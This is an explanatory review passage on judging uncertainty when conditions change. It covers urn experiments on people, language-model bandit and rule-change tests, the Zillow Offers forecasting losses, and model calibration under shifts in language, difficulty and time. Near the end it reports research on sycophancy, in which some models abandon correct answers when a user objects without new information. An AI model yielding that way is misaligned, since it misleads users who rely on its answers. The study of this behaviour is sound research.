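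The finance executives also widened their forecast ranges too little in turbulent markets, but they had to judge the turbulence for themselves. The urn players could see the true switch probability on the screen, so every one of them could have reported it correctly if asked. Their error shows up only in the rate of change implied by their answers, so asking an agent about its environment is not a sufficient test.

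### Whether practice helps

The settings changed from round to round, so participants had little chance to get used to any of them. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to Detect Change*, therefore assigned each of 240 people to a single setting for 20 rounds and showed them after every round whether and when the switch had happened. In the first four rounds, participants earned 84.2% of what Bayes' rule would have earned, and this rose only to 86.6% in the last four. System neglect shrank but did not disappear. In the last four rounds, 39 of 48 comparisons between settings still went in the predicted direction. Participants overreacted outright in the most stable, noisiest settings.

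Participants learned most when the signals were precise. With 90/10 urns, they gave blue balls too little weight at first, but came closer to the right weight with practice. With 60/40 urns, they weighted the balls about right from the start, and practice didn't change this. Participants facing a 20% switch probability also became more sensitive to it, but still acted as if it were lower than it was.

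Li, Massey and Wu looked to the feedback to explain why learning differed between settings. When a blue ball appears and a red one follows immediately, the blue one looks like a false alarm, even if the urn really has switched. The share of new blue balls that were immediately followed by a red one accounted for 40% of the difference in learning. This explanation is tentative, because there were only 12 settings and no experiment varied this share on its own. If it is right, experience will help an agent least in noisy surroundings. The researchers suggest that organisations could wait for more evidence before reacting to a sign of change. They would then act on fewer false alarms, but in a volatile setting they would also respond later to real changes.

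In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and found even stronger compression. Participants behaved as though a switch probability of 1% were 3.7% and one of 10% were 6.5%, so a tenfold difference became less than twofold.

Neglect of volatility and neglect of noise seem to be separate weaknesses. People who were insensitive to the switch probability were no more likely than others to be insensitive to the mix of balls. The scans also linked the two sensitivities to different parts of the brain. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, tracked participants' stated belief that the urn had switched and reflected how sensitive each person was to the switch probability. Activity in a network in the frontal and parietal lobes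 tracked the strength of the evidence in each ball and reflected sensitivity to the mix. Training someone to judge how reliable signals are may therefore do little to improve their judgment of how often things change, though nobody has tested this directly.

The journal's editors note that other mechanisms could produce the same answers. Participants who see several switch probabilities may be drawn towards the average, or people may dislike reporting extreme probabilities. Li, Massey and Wu's experiment counts against the first explanation, because each participant saw only one setting and system neglect persisted.

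### Language models when payoffs stay the same

Researchers usually test language models on a different task, the bandit, named after the slot machine. The player chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards and learns about an option only by trying it. Trying an option to learn about it is called exploration, and choosing the one that looks best is called exploitation. A bandit result can show how well a model adapts to change only if the payoffs changed during the task.

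The rules did not change in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026). In each run, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 or Gemini-2.5 chose 100 times between two planets where it might find gold. Either both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, or one yielded it 75% of the time and the other 25%. The researchers ran each condition 200 times.

The models mostly stuck with one planet. With equal payoffs and the least random output settings, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. People in an earlier study had divided their choices about evenly. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time.

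But this stubbornness did not lower the models' scores. They found gold about 25 times in 100, which is what any strategy would average when both planets are equally likely to give gold. When one planet was better, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.2 and Gemini-2.5 averaged 74.2 under the same output settings, while always choosing the better planet would average 75. The researchers also fitted a learning model and found low learning rates. Piray and Daw's formula shows that a low learning rate is correct in a world that never changes, once an agent has some experience.

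Wang, Ward and Zhang criticise the models for exploring too little when information is valuable. Nothing available to the models showed that the planets were equally good, so settling on one early was risky, even though it turned out to be harmless. The format also allowed only a one-letter answer, with no room for reasoning. The experiment can show that these models commit early and rarely check again, but not that they would miss a change. If the chosen planet got worse, the losses would appear in the model's own results, whereas an improvement in the other planet would appear only if the model visited it again. The researchers name changing payoffs as a next step.

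### Language models when payoffs or rules change

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained further on human choices from 160 experiments to imitate people. One option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. These rates swapped only once, without warning, after 50 choices.

Centaur was better than Llama 3.1, the model it came from, at predicting the next choice in another player's sequence, but it adapted less when it had to play for itself. Across 32 runs, its shift to the newly better option was weak and varied widely. In some runs it never shifted, and in others it wavered between the options as if at random. Llama 3.1 switched more clearly. A model can predict well without adapting because players usually repeat their last choice. A program that always predicts a repeat is wrong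 only on the few occasions when the player switches, but it never switches when it plays alone. Developers therefore have to let an agent act and observe the results, rather than rely on how well it predicts recorded decisions.

The comparison sequences came from a simple simulated learner, so this test does not show how Centaur compares with people. Each run also had only one swap, so the test cannot show whether a model adapts faster when changes are more frequent.

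Other models have coped well with changing rules when the feedback was clear. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models a card-sorting task in which the player must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number. The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row. Players were told that the rule could change, but not when. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all made more correct matches than the 120 human participants, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many as the humans.

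Except for DeepSeek-R1, most of the models' errors came from applying the old rule after it had changed, while people made more errors of other kinds. Some of these old-rule errors are unavoidable rather than signs of rigidity, because a player cannot know about an unannounced change until an answer fails. A player who makes few careless mistakes will therefore be left mostly with errors of this kind. The task is also much easier than the urns in one respect, because its feedback has no noise. A player who has found the rule can be certain that it has changed after a single "incorrect", but cannot be certain of a change in the urn task after a single blue ball.

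In a separate betting task from the same study, people bet more as the odds improved, while the models' bets barely changed. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of their points whatever the odds. But betting the maximum every time gave the highest expected score, so these flat bets are not evidence that the models failed to detect the odds, and they cannot be used to measure how uncertain the models were.

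Change can also be perfectly predictable. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) includes a bandit task in which the rewarded option reverses in a regular two-step pattern. A player who has spotted the pattern faces no uncertainty, however often the reward moves. All the models tested, including GPT-4o, missed the pattern and kept making the same mistakes across 20 blocks. These models are now old, and the result covers only one pattern.

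In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing stable and volatile settings. They used one bandit task with two options whose average payoffs were fixed, and another with four options whose average payoffs drifted. From the choices, they estimated each player's directed exploration, which is how much the player favoured options it was unsure about. When average payoffs were fixed, letting models reason before they answered raised their directed exploration, and some models reached or passed the human level.

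Reasoning helped less when payoffs drifted. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 still tended to avoid the options they had the least information about, even when the prompt encouraged them to reason aloud. This is a poor strategy when payoffs drift, because an option that was poor 50 rounds ago may now be the best. People lost the least payoff through their choices, although models built to reason came close in some conditions.

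The drifting task also had twice as many options as the stable one and lasted 300 rounds instead of ten. Zhang and colleagues' models may have struggled with the drift, the number of options or the long record of past choices. The experiment cannot separate these, so it does not establish that language models handle stability well and volatility badly.

None of these tasks required a model to report how sure it was. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) comes closer, because it measures uncertainty from a language model's output probabilities. The model saw 1,000 random numbers centred on 300, then numbers centred on 700. The centre of its predictions moved quickly to the new value, but their spread increased after the jump and took longer to settle, so for a while the model was less sure of what came next. This is a sensible response to a change of rules, though a jump this large is hard to mistake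 for noise. A change is harder to recognise when the first few numbers after it could still have come from the old series.

Telling a model when the rules have changed may also help. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, gave pretrained forecasting models information about change points. Without retraining, the models made better forecasts of infectious disease and of market volatility around the US central bank's interest-rate announcements. But a calendar of announcements is easier to use than a switch probability, because it gives the date of a possible change and not just its likelihood.

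### The missing test

No published study appears to have given language models the same task at several rates of change with everything else held constant. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) varied how stable the environment was, but they were studying how networks learn during training on curve-fitting and character-recognition tasks.

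In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, Piray (2026) proves that when an ideal agent chooses among options whose values drift, more volatility never reduces the value of exploring an option, and more noise never increases it, though both make the agent less certain. For example, if roads often close and reopen, a commuter learns something useful by trying the other route now and then. If travel times merely vary a lot from day to day, one trip by the other route reveals little. Many standard exploration methods ignore this difference and explore more whenever uncertainty rises. Piray knows of no experiment that has tested the prediction, even in people.

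The urn task would be a good first test for language models because anyone can run it thousands of times and calculate the right answer for each ball. But if the prompt states the switch probability and the mix of balls, a model that reasons can apply Bayes' rule, and a high score may show only that it can do the arithmetic. Hiding both numbers and making the model estimate them from earlier rounds would be more informative. Massey and Wu also left open how well people do when they have to estimate these numbers, and noted that decision makers do not know them in most situations.

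## Zillow's house-buying business and its forecast errors

Zillow, an American property website, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 on houses it had bought at prices based on forecasts. Like most decision makers, it had to estimate for itself how fast conditions were changing. Zillow said house prices had been much harder to predict than it expected. Former employees said managers had also pushed the company to overpay.

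### How Zillow Offers worked

Zillow is best known for the Zestimate, a computer estimate of what a home is worth. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes from their owners, repaired them and resold them. Kessler Topaz's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which the law firm filed on behalf of Zillow's shareholders, describes how Zillow set its prices. Zillow usually started with the Zestimate. Analysts adjusted it, and other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. If the owner was interested in the first offer, Zillow inspected the home, subtracted the cost of repairs and made a final offer.

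Zillow's system was pricing software, not an autonomous agent. Managers decided how many homes to buy, how much risk to take and when to stop.

Zillow meant to make money from fees, not from rising prices. Zillow (2021) told investors on a November call that this depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. The company aimed to keep its average return within 2% of breakeven. According to its 2021 annual report, *Form 10-K*, the average home sold for $387,600 that year, so the target allowed an average gain or loss of about $7,750 per home.

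### What happened in 2021

The average return before interest was 668 basis points in the last quarter of 2020, 549 in the first quarter of 2021 and 576 in the second. In November, Zillow told investors to expect a loss of 500 to 700 basis points in the fourth quarter. Zillow (2022) reported to shareholders that the actual loss was 619 basis points, or $24,738 per home.

Meanwhile, the company was buying far more homes.

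| 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Homes owned at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 |
| Second quarter | 3,805 | about 2,100 | 3,142 |
| Third quarter | 9,680 | 3,032 | about 9,800 |
| Fourth quarter | 8,594 | 8,353 | about 10,000 |

Zillow stopped signing new contracts in October, but it still had to complete those it had already signed. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about 25% of its workforce. It had reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

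The write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million. The company's Homes segment, which consisted almost entirely of Zillow Offers, lost $881 million before tax. It had also lost $320 million in 2020, so forecast errors were not its only problem.

### Why a small average error was misleading

In early 2021, Zillow's executives had what looked like good evidence that the company's offers were accurate. They compared the offers that owners had turned down with the prices those homes eventually sold for. Kessler Topaz's complaint quotes the chief analytics officer as saying the difference was less than 1%, and the chief operating officer as saying it was one basis point (0.01%).

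But an average error can be close to zero even when individual errors are large, because overestimates cancel underestimates. The simple average of the second-quarter gain and the fourth-quarter loss is a loss of about 22 basis points, well within Zillow's target.

A calm market can hide large errors in another way. Part of the error on each home comes from something specific to that home, such as a damp basement the inspector missed. The rest comes from the forecast for the whole market, so it affects every home bought at about the same time. Across thousands of homes, the home-specific errors mostly cancel out but the shared error remains. The table shows the effect for an invented company that sells 2,000 homes a quarter, assuming errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

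| | Calm market | Changing market |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error specific to each home | 10% | 10% |
| Standard deviation of the shared error | 1% | 5% |
| Median size of the error on a single home | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| Chance that the quarter's average error is within 2% | 95% | 31% |

Between the two columns, the median error on individual homes rises only from 6.8% to 7.5%, but the share of quarters in which the company misses its 2% target rises from one in 20 to more than two in three. The Zestimate's actual median error for homes that were not on the market was 7.26%, which is consistent with either column. Checking more sales from the same calm period would not reveal the danger. The finance chiefs' forecasts had a similar limitation, because thousands of them covered only 40 outcomes.

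Zillow lost money even though house prices were still rising. Its chief financial officer, Allen Parker, told investors that its forecasts had not kept up when price growth accelerated in early 2021. Prices rose much more slowly in the second half of the year.

Suppose monthly price growth rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. A model that still assumes 0.5% will underestimate prices four months ahead by about 4%, which gives the company an unexpected profit. If the model switches to 1.5% just as growth falls back to 0.5%, it will overestimate prices by about the same amount. In June 2021, Zillow upgraded the Zestimate to respond faster to market trends. A faster model corrects its errors sooner, but it does not predict the next change in growth.

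Before Zillow's largest purchases began in July, its returns had missed the target for three quarters in a row. The misses were all on the profitable side, but they were still a warning, because a gain of 549 basis points is as far from breakeven as a loss of the same size. According to the complaint, managers concluded that their offers were too low. They could instead have concluded that their forecasts were less reliable than they had thought, and bought fewer homes until they understood why.

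### How scale made the error expensive

The second-quarter gain and the fourth-quarter loss were similar as percentages, but the loss was much larger in dollars. Before interest, Zillow made about $44 million on the homes it sold in the second quarter and lost about $207 million on those it sold in the fourth. Buying more homes helps the errors specific to each home cancel out, but it does not reduce the error shared across homes, and it puts more money at stake.

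The delay between buying and selling also made the error more expensive. Zillow could not tell how accurate a forecast was until it sold the home, months later. By the end of September it owned about 9,800 homes and had another 8,200 under contract (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*).

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said the business would have to be ten or twenty times larger to achieve the economies of scale it needed. He told investors that errors like these, at that size, would probably put the whole company at risk at some point.

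### Was unpredictability the cause?

Barton's explanation was that Zillow's error rate had been "far more volatile than we ever expected possible". As a company executive, he had reason to prefer this explanation to saying that managers had knowingly overpaid. Zillow's financial reports show how much it lost, but they don't establish why.

Some outside evidence supports him. In November 2021, forecasts for house prices in 2022 ranged from a 2.5% fall to a 16% rise (Fortune, 2021). This wide range suggests that others also found the market hard to predict, although disagreement among forecasters is not a direct measure of unpredictability.

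Zillow's forecast of its own losses was also wrong, this time because it was too pessimistic. In November it expected further write-downs of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, but they came to $93 million, which the company attributed to higher resale prices than it had expected. Zillow had already admitted that it could not predict prices, yet it gave a range only $25 million wide, and the actual write-downs were $147 million below the bottom of that range.

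Zillow's confidence beforehand is harder to judge. The 200-point limit was a target with no probability attached, so researchers can't test its calibration as they did for the finance chiefs' ranges.

**Labour shortages.** When Zillow stopped signing contracts in October, it blamed a repair backlog and shortages of workers and supplies. Delays add costs and leave a company exposed to changes in house prices for longer. The complaint's three estimates of the cost of holding a home average about $208 a day. At that rate, 30 extra days would cost $6,240, about a quarter of the average fourth-quarter loss. Delays would have had to add about four months to account for the whole loss. According to the complaint, Zillow was responsible for part of the shortage because it had cut what it paid contractors by about 20%.

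**Sellers who knew more than Zillow.** Homeowners know about problems that a buyer can miss. In Michigan Public's *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes*, the economist Bill Wheaton compares this to health insurance, which attracts people who already have health problems. In the business-school teaching case *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022) also suggest that sellers' better knowledge contributed to the failure of Zillow's house-buying business.

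Suppose Zillow offers $400,000 for each of two homes, one worth $380,000 and the other $420,000. Its average error is zero, but if only the first owner accepts, it overpays by $20,000. Only about 10% of serious sellers accepted Zillow's offers, so the homes it bought may have been quite different from the rest. The executives' accuracy check could not detect this problem because it covered only homes whose owners had said no. But Zillow faced the same problem in its profitable quarters, so it cannot explain the swing on its own.

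The complaint draws on interviews with former employees and on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, Bloomberg and *Business Insider*. It alleges that in spring 2021 Zillow was behind both its purchasing target and its main rival, Opendoor. Managers responded with "Project Ketchup", which automatically raised the prices that software and analysts had set. The *Journal* reported that one of these additions could be as much as 7%. A former employee estimated that the additions made between May and July raised offers by 7% to 8% on average.

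If that estimate is right, the additions account for more than half of the swing from a gain of 576 basis points to a loss of 619. Subtracting 750 basis points from the second-quarter return leaves a loss of 174, which is within Zillow's target. Slower price growth, delays and the choice of homes would have to explain the remaining 445. The calculation is rough because it relies on one person's recollection and the additions varied between homes.

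Outside analysts also found that Zillow had overpaid. Kahn describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes Zillow had put up for sale. In Austin, Zillow was asking 7% less on average than it had paid. Zillow would lose 2% across the whole sample if it got its asking prices. Either a bad forecast or a deliberate decision to pay more could explain these figures.

Managers may have raised offers because they were sure that prices would keep rising quickly, or because they were willing to take a larger risk to gain market share. Only the first would be overconfidence. The former employee who estimated the additions said he was told that Zillow was willing to take more risk, but Zillow said in its annual report that it overpaid "unintentionally". A judge allowed most of the shareholders' case to proceed in December 2022, according to Kessler Topaz's *Zillow Group, Inc* case page, but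 the allegations remain unproven. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

Escalating a decision to a person is useful only if that person has the power to change it. If the allegations are true, human review failed as a safeguard at Zillow because analysts lacked that power. One analyst said he could change other figures in the pricing spreadsheet but not the automatic addition. When analysts complained that the additions were too high, the machine-learning team insisted that they were correct.

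Opendoor and Offerpad kept buying homes after Zillow stopped, so unpredictable prices did not make the business impossible. But the slowdown affected them too. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median markup on homes resold by such companies fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third. Those figures include Zillow's own sales, so they do not show how well its rivals forecast prices. The rivals also had more reason to continue, because buying homes was their main business, while Zillow had a profitable advertising business to protect.

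Misjudged unpredictability is therefore plausibly part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. Barton said Zillow could fix its forecasts in most markets, but would still have to plan for large errors in future. That meant raising more capital or making lower offers. About 90% of serious sellers were already rejecting its offers, and lower ones would have driven away more sellers, especially those with the better homes. With a more realistic estimate of its own errors, Zillow might have seen this before it owned 10,000 homes, but that alone would not have made the business profitable.

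## Language models' calibration when the questions change

Zillow judged its forecasts by how they had done in one market and then relied on them in another. A developer takes the same risk by checking a language model's confidence on one set of questions and then using the model on a different set. Researchers call it a distribution shift when the data a system receives in use differ from the data used to train or tune it. The new questions may be harder, in another language, or about events after training ended.

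### Three ways to read confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model is shown its own earlier answer and asked to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Other researchers ask for a number, but models tend to give round ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies on one test, compared with 61.1% for models built to reason before answering.

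Another way to measure confidence is to use token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the reply has to begin "My answer is:", the probability that the next token is "C" can serve as the model's confidence in option C. Some companies do not release these probabilities. Michael and colleagues point out that they are also misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the model has written that the answer must be C, the token after "My answer is:" is almost certain to be "C", however bad the reasoning was.

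The last way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers match, the confidence is 0.70. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods of measuring uncertainty, and two based on agreement did best overall, although the results depended on the task. Measuring agreement takes more computation because the model has to answer many times, and a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time.

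### Temperature scaling

Developers can correct a model's confidence after training. The usual method is temperature scaling, which adjusts every confidence with a single number, T. The model gives each option a score x, and the confidence in option i is

exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the options. With T = 1, confidence stays as it was. A larger T brings the options' probabilities closer together. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest calibration error on past questions with known answers.

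Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, applied temperature scaling to Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, using 40,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. The best temperature, T, was 3.3. If the two options score 5 and 0, dividing the scores by 3.3 lowers the model's confidence in its answer from 99.3% to 82%.

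Temperature scaling never changes which option has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. With two options, it also keeps the confidences in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change either. Because it applies one fixed correction to every case, it works only while new cases resemble the old ones. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that it removed only part of the overconfidence after a shift in the data.

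More elaborate corrections can fail in the same way. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) tested separate models and small add-ons trained to predict whether an answer is right. These predictors could improve calibration on familiar kinds of task, but the gains often disappeared on unfamiliar coding and factual questions.

### Less sure, but not by enough

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimates of classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, got worse as the test data became less like the training data. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues had language models predict whether they would know an answer. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the models did this reasonably well, but that their calibration was worse on unfamiliar tasks.

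A model can become less confident after the questions change and still end up overconfident. Suppose its accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.90. On new questions, accuracy falls to 0.70 but mean confidence falls only to 0.85, leaving a gap of 0.15. ECE is then at least 0.15, because it cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. If the model escalates only when its confidence is below 0.80, it would still act on a typical new question, with only a 0.70 chance of being right.

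### A change of language

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurement. It tested 25 "decision models", which are language models tuned to give a probability for each option in a choice, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. Other software acts directly on those probabilities. The main comparison used 25,626 items, with the same questions in English and up to 13 other languages, so any difference in results came from the language or the translation, not the subject.

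On average, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower in other languages than in English, while confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Accuracy fell in all 325 combinations of model and language, and overconfidence grew in 301 of them. For each model, the researchers also found the confidence threshold above which 95% of answers were correct in English, and applied it unchanged to the other languages.

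| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 95.0% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

The models escalated more questions in Tamil, where 80% of answers passed the threshold, compared with 85% in English. But out of every 1,000 questions, about 80 wrong answers still passed in Tamil and 43 in English.

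Raising the threshold for Tamil brought accepted answers back to 95% correct, but the models had to hand over 40% of the Tamil questions. They had to hand over so many because their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil (AUROC 0.853) than in English (0.895).

Fitting a separate temperature for each language on 500 labelled questions reduced expected calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English temperature overcorrected and left the models underconfident by 2.1 points. A developer therefore needs labelled questions in each new language, and these are hardest to find in the languages where the models do worst.

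How much accuracy a decision model lost depended heavily on which general-purpose model it was built on. In Tamil, the eight built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. The true losses may be larger than the averages, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English items. The decision models did better on its translations than on human translations of the same questions in every comparison Du and colleagues made.

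*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found significantly better calibration in English than in every other language tested except French. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a correction based on agreement between answers. When the language changed, the correction had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. The way a developer measures confidence can therefore affect how well calibrated it remains when the questions change.

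### Harder and easier questions

A model can be almost perfectly calibrated on one kind of question and badly calibrated on another. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was 0.018 on GSM8K (school maths problems), 0.521 on AIME (a maths competition) and 0.549 on SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). *Beyond Confidence* (2026) measured how far the stated confidence of 12 models exceeded their accuracy. The gap ranged from −0.03 to 0.41 on standard tasks and from 0.20 to 0.63 on hard ones.

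Those comparisons change the questions as well as the difficulty. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that avoids this. It gives a model a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and asks it to guess the age at which the person died. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. American life tables show the real probability for any guess, and the researchers can make the task easier just by widening the margin.

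On the hardest version, with a margin of one year, the 11 models were 34.2% confident on average, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being close enough. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and the true chance was 92.0%. Their confidence rose by only 46 points between the two versions, while the true chance rose by 82. An agent with an escalation threshold of 0.85 would typically ask for help on the easiest version, even though it was right more often than the threshold required.

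People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy, so confidence changes less than accuracy does when difficulty changes. Participants in the urn experiments similarly adjusted to the switch probability, but not enough.

The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. The researchers measured how much each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence fully adjusted to difficulty and 1 means, roughly, that it did not adjust at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The five reasoning models averaged 0.168 and the six chat models 0.732. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and some may have seen the life tables in training, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Still, the differences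 between models show that the hard-easy effect is not a fixed property of language models.

### Questions about the future

Forecasting is inherently uncertain, so a model's low accuracy is not a fault if its confidence is equally low. If the questions are settled after its training data end, the model also cannot have memorized the answers.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. All the questions closed after 1 October 2025, the latest of the models' training cutoffs.

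| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 |

When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. That is better than answering "no" every time, which would have been wrong 40% of the time, but worse than their confidence implied.

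Nel also reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but that figure is unreliable. GPT-5.2 was supposed to give the probability of "yes", and it gave a number below 50% for only one of 300 questions. If these numbers were probabilities of "yes", it would have been predicting "yes" nearly every time, and its accuracy would have been about 40%, not 65%. It probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose. The mean confidence in the table is unaffected, because a 10% chance of "yes" and 90% confidence in "no" both count as 90%.

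Nel's test has no earlier period for comparison. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared about 1,500 questions from Polymarket, another betting site, settled by the end of 2024 with about 1,500 settled on or after 30 June 2025. Each model saw only the question and gave a probability. Their detailed breakdown covers Claude Opus but doesn't specify which of the two versions they tested. The version matters little, because only 51 of the later questions were settled before the newer version's training cutoff.

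Opus became better calibrated on the later questions. The part of its Brier score due to miscalibration fell from 0.023 to 0.012, which means the typical gap between forecast and frequency shrank from about 15 percentage points to 11. But its forecasts also became less informative. The part of the score that measures how well it told likely events from unlikely ones fell from 0.048 to 0.034. The margins of error overlap and the two periods contain different questions, so neither change is certain.

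Li and colleagues suggest that the models hedged, giving forecasts closer to the average rate when they could not have seen the outcome. If so, a shift in time may produce cautious forecasts that give little information about any one question, rather than overconfidence. The four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later questions, only slightly better than the 0.216 from forecasting the average rate every time. The correlation between their errors also rose from 0.53 to 0.75, so asking several Claude models to forecast a new event adds little independent evidence.

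The two studies used different models, questions and ways of asking. Nel's models reasoned and committed to "yes" or "no" before stating a confidence, while the models in the Polymarket study gave only a probability. Committing first may have made Nel's models more confident, but neither study tested this.

### Hidden information

An agent may also face a fact that is already settled but hidden from it. Joshi studied this with a version of chess in which each player has a royal piece and can secretly transfer its royal status to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was, and the software recorded its actual location.

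The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. It captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be royal, and only one of them was. Its Brier score across all its captures was 0.145, worse than the 0.020 it would have scored by spreading its confidence evenly over the opponent's pieces.

Captures are a biased sample, because pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be royal. But the model's probabilities were also worse than an even spread when Joshi scored every turn after transfers became possible. Even a tracking program with full access to the game's internal records could not reliably beat an even spread, so the model was not missing a skill that would have found the piece. The setting was close to unpredictable, and the right response was low confidence.

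The result may not apply widely, because a separate comparison of 15 models ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite worst calibrated. Four other set-ups did better, from 2 correct out of 14 for GPT-5-mini to 4 out of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these samples are tiny. Flash-Lite's moves also seem to have depended little on its beliefs. In 74% of the 91 captures where it had named at least two candidates, it took a piece it had not named, so a threshold on its stated confidence might not have controlled what it did.

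### Correct answers abandoned under challenge

A change in the conversation can distort a model's confidence even when the question stays the same. In the latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told each model another model's answer and how accurate that other model was. By Bayes' rule, a model that is 80% sure should fall to 63% if an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, and rise to 90% if the adviser agrees.

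The models gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule justifies, but they also changed their answers less often when their first answers were visible to them. Averaged over all the advice conditions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when the researchers hid it.

Many objections contain no information. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such objections led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. Models are most likely to change the answers they are least certain of. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with and without a user's objection. On moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when a model's repeated answers had been split than when they had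 all agreed. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) also found that low initial confidence predicted which answers a model would give up, and that confidence fell over several rounds of persuasion before the answer changed.

Changing an answer after an objection can be right, since the first answer may have been wrong. Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems to distinguish justified changes from mistaken ones. Under a fairly confident objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often, by 51.1 points. The models differed because Sonnet usually redid the calculation, while Haiku mostly changed its answer without showing any working. Sonnet showed working in 15% of its replies when there was no objection, and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections. A developer who uses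 "Are you sure?" to test an agent's confidence should therefore look at whether the agent checked its work as well as whether it changed its answer.

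## Coding agents predicting their own success

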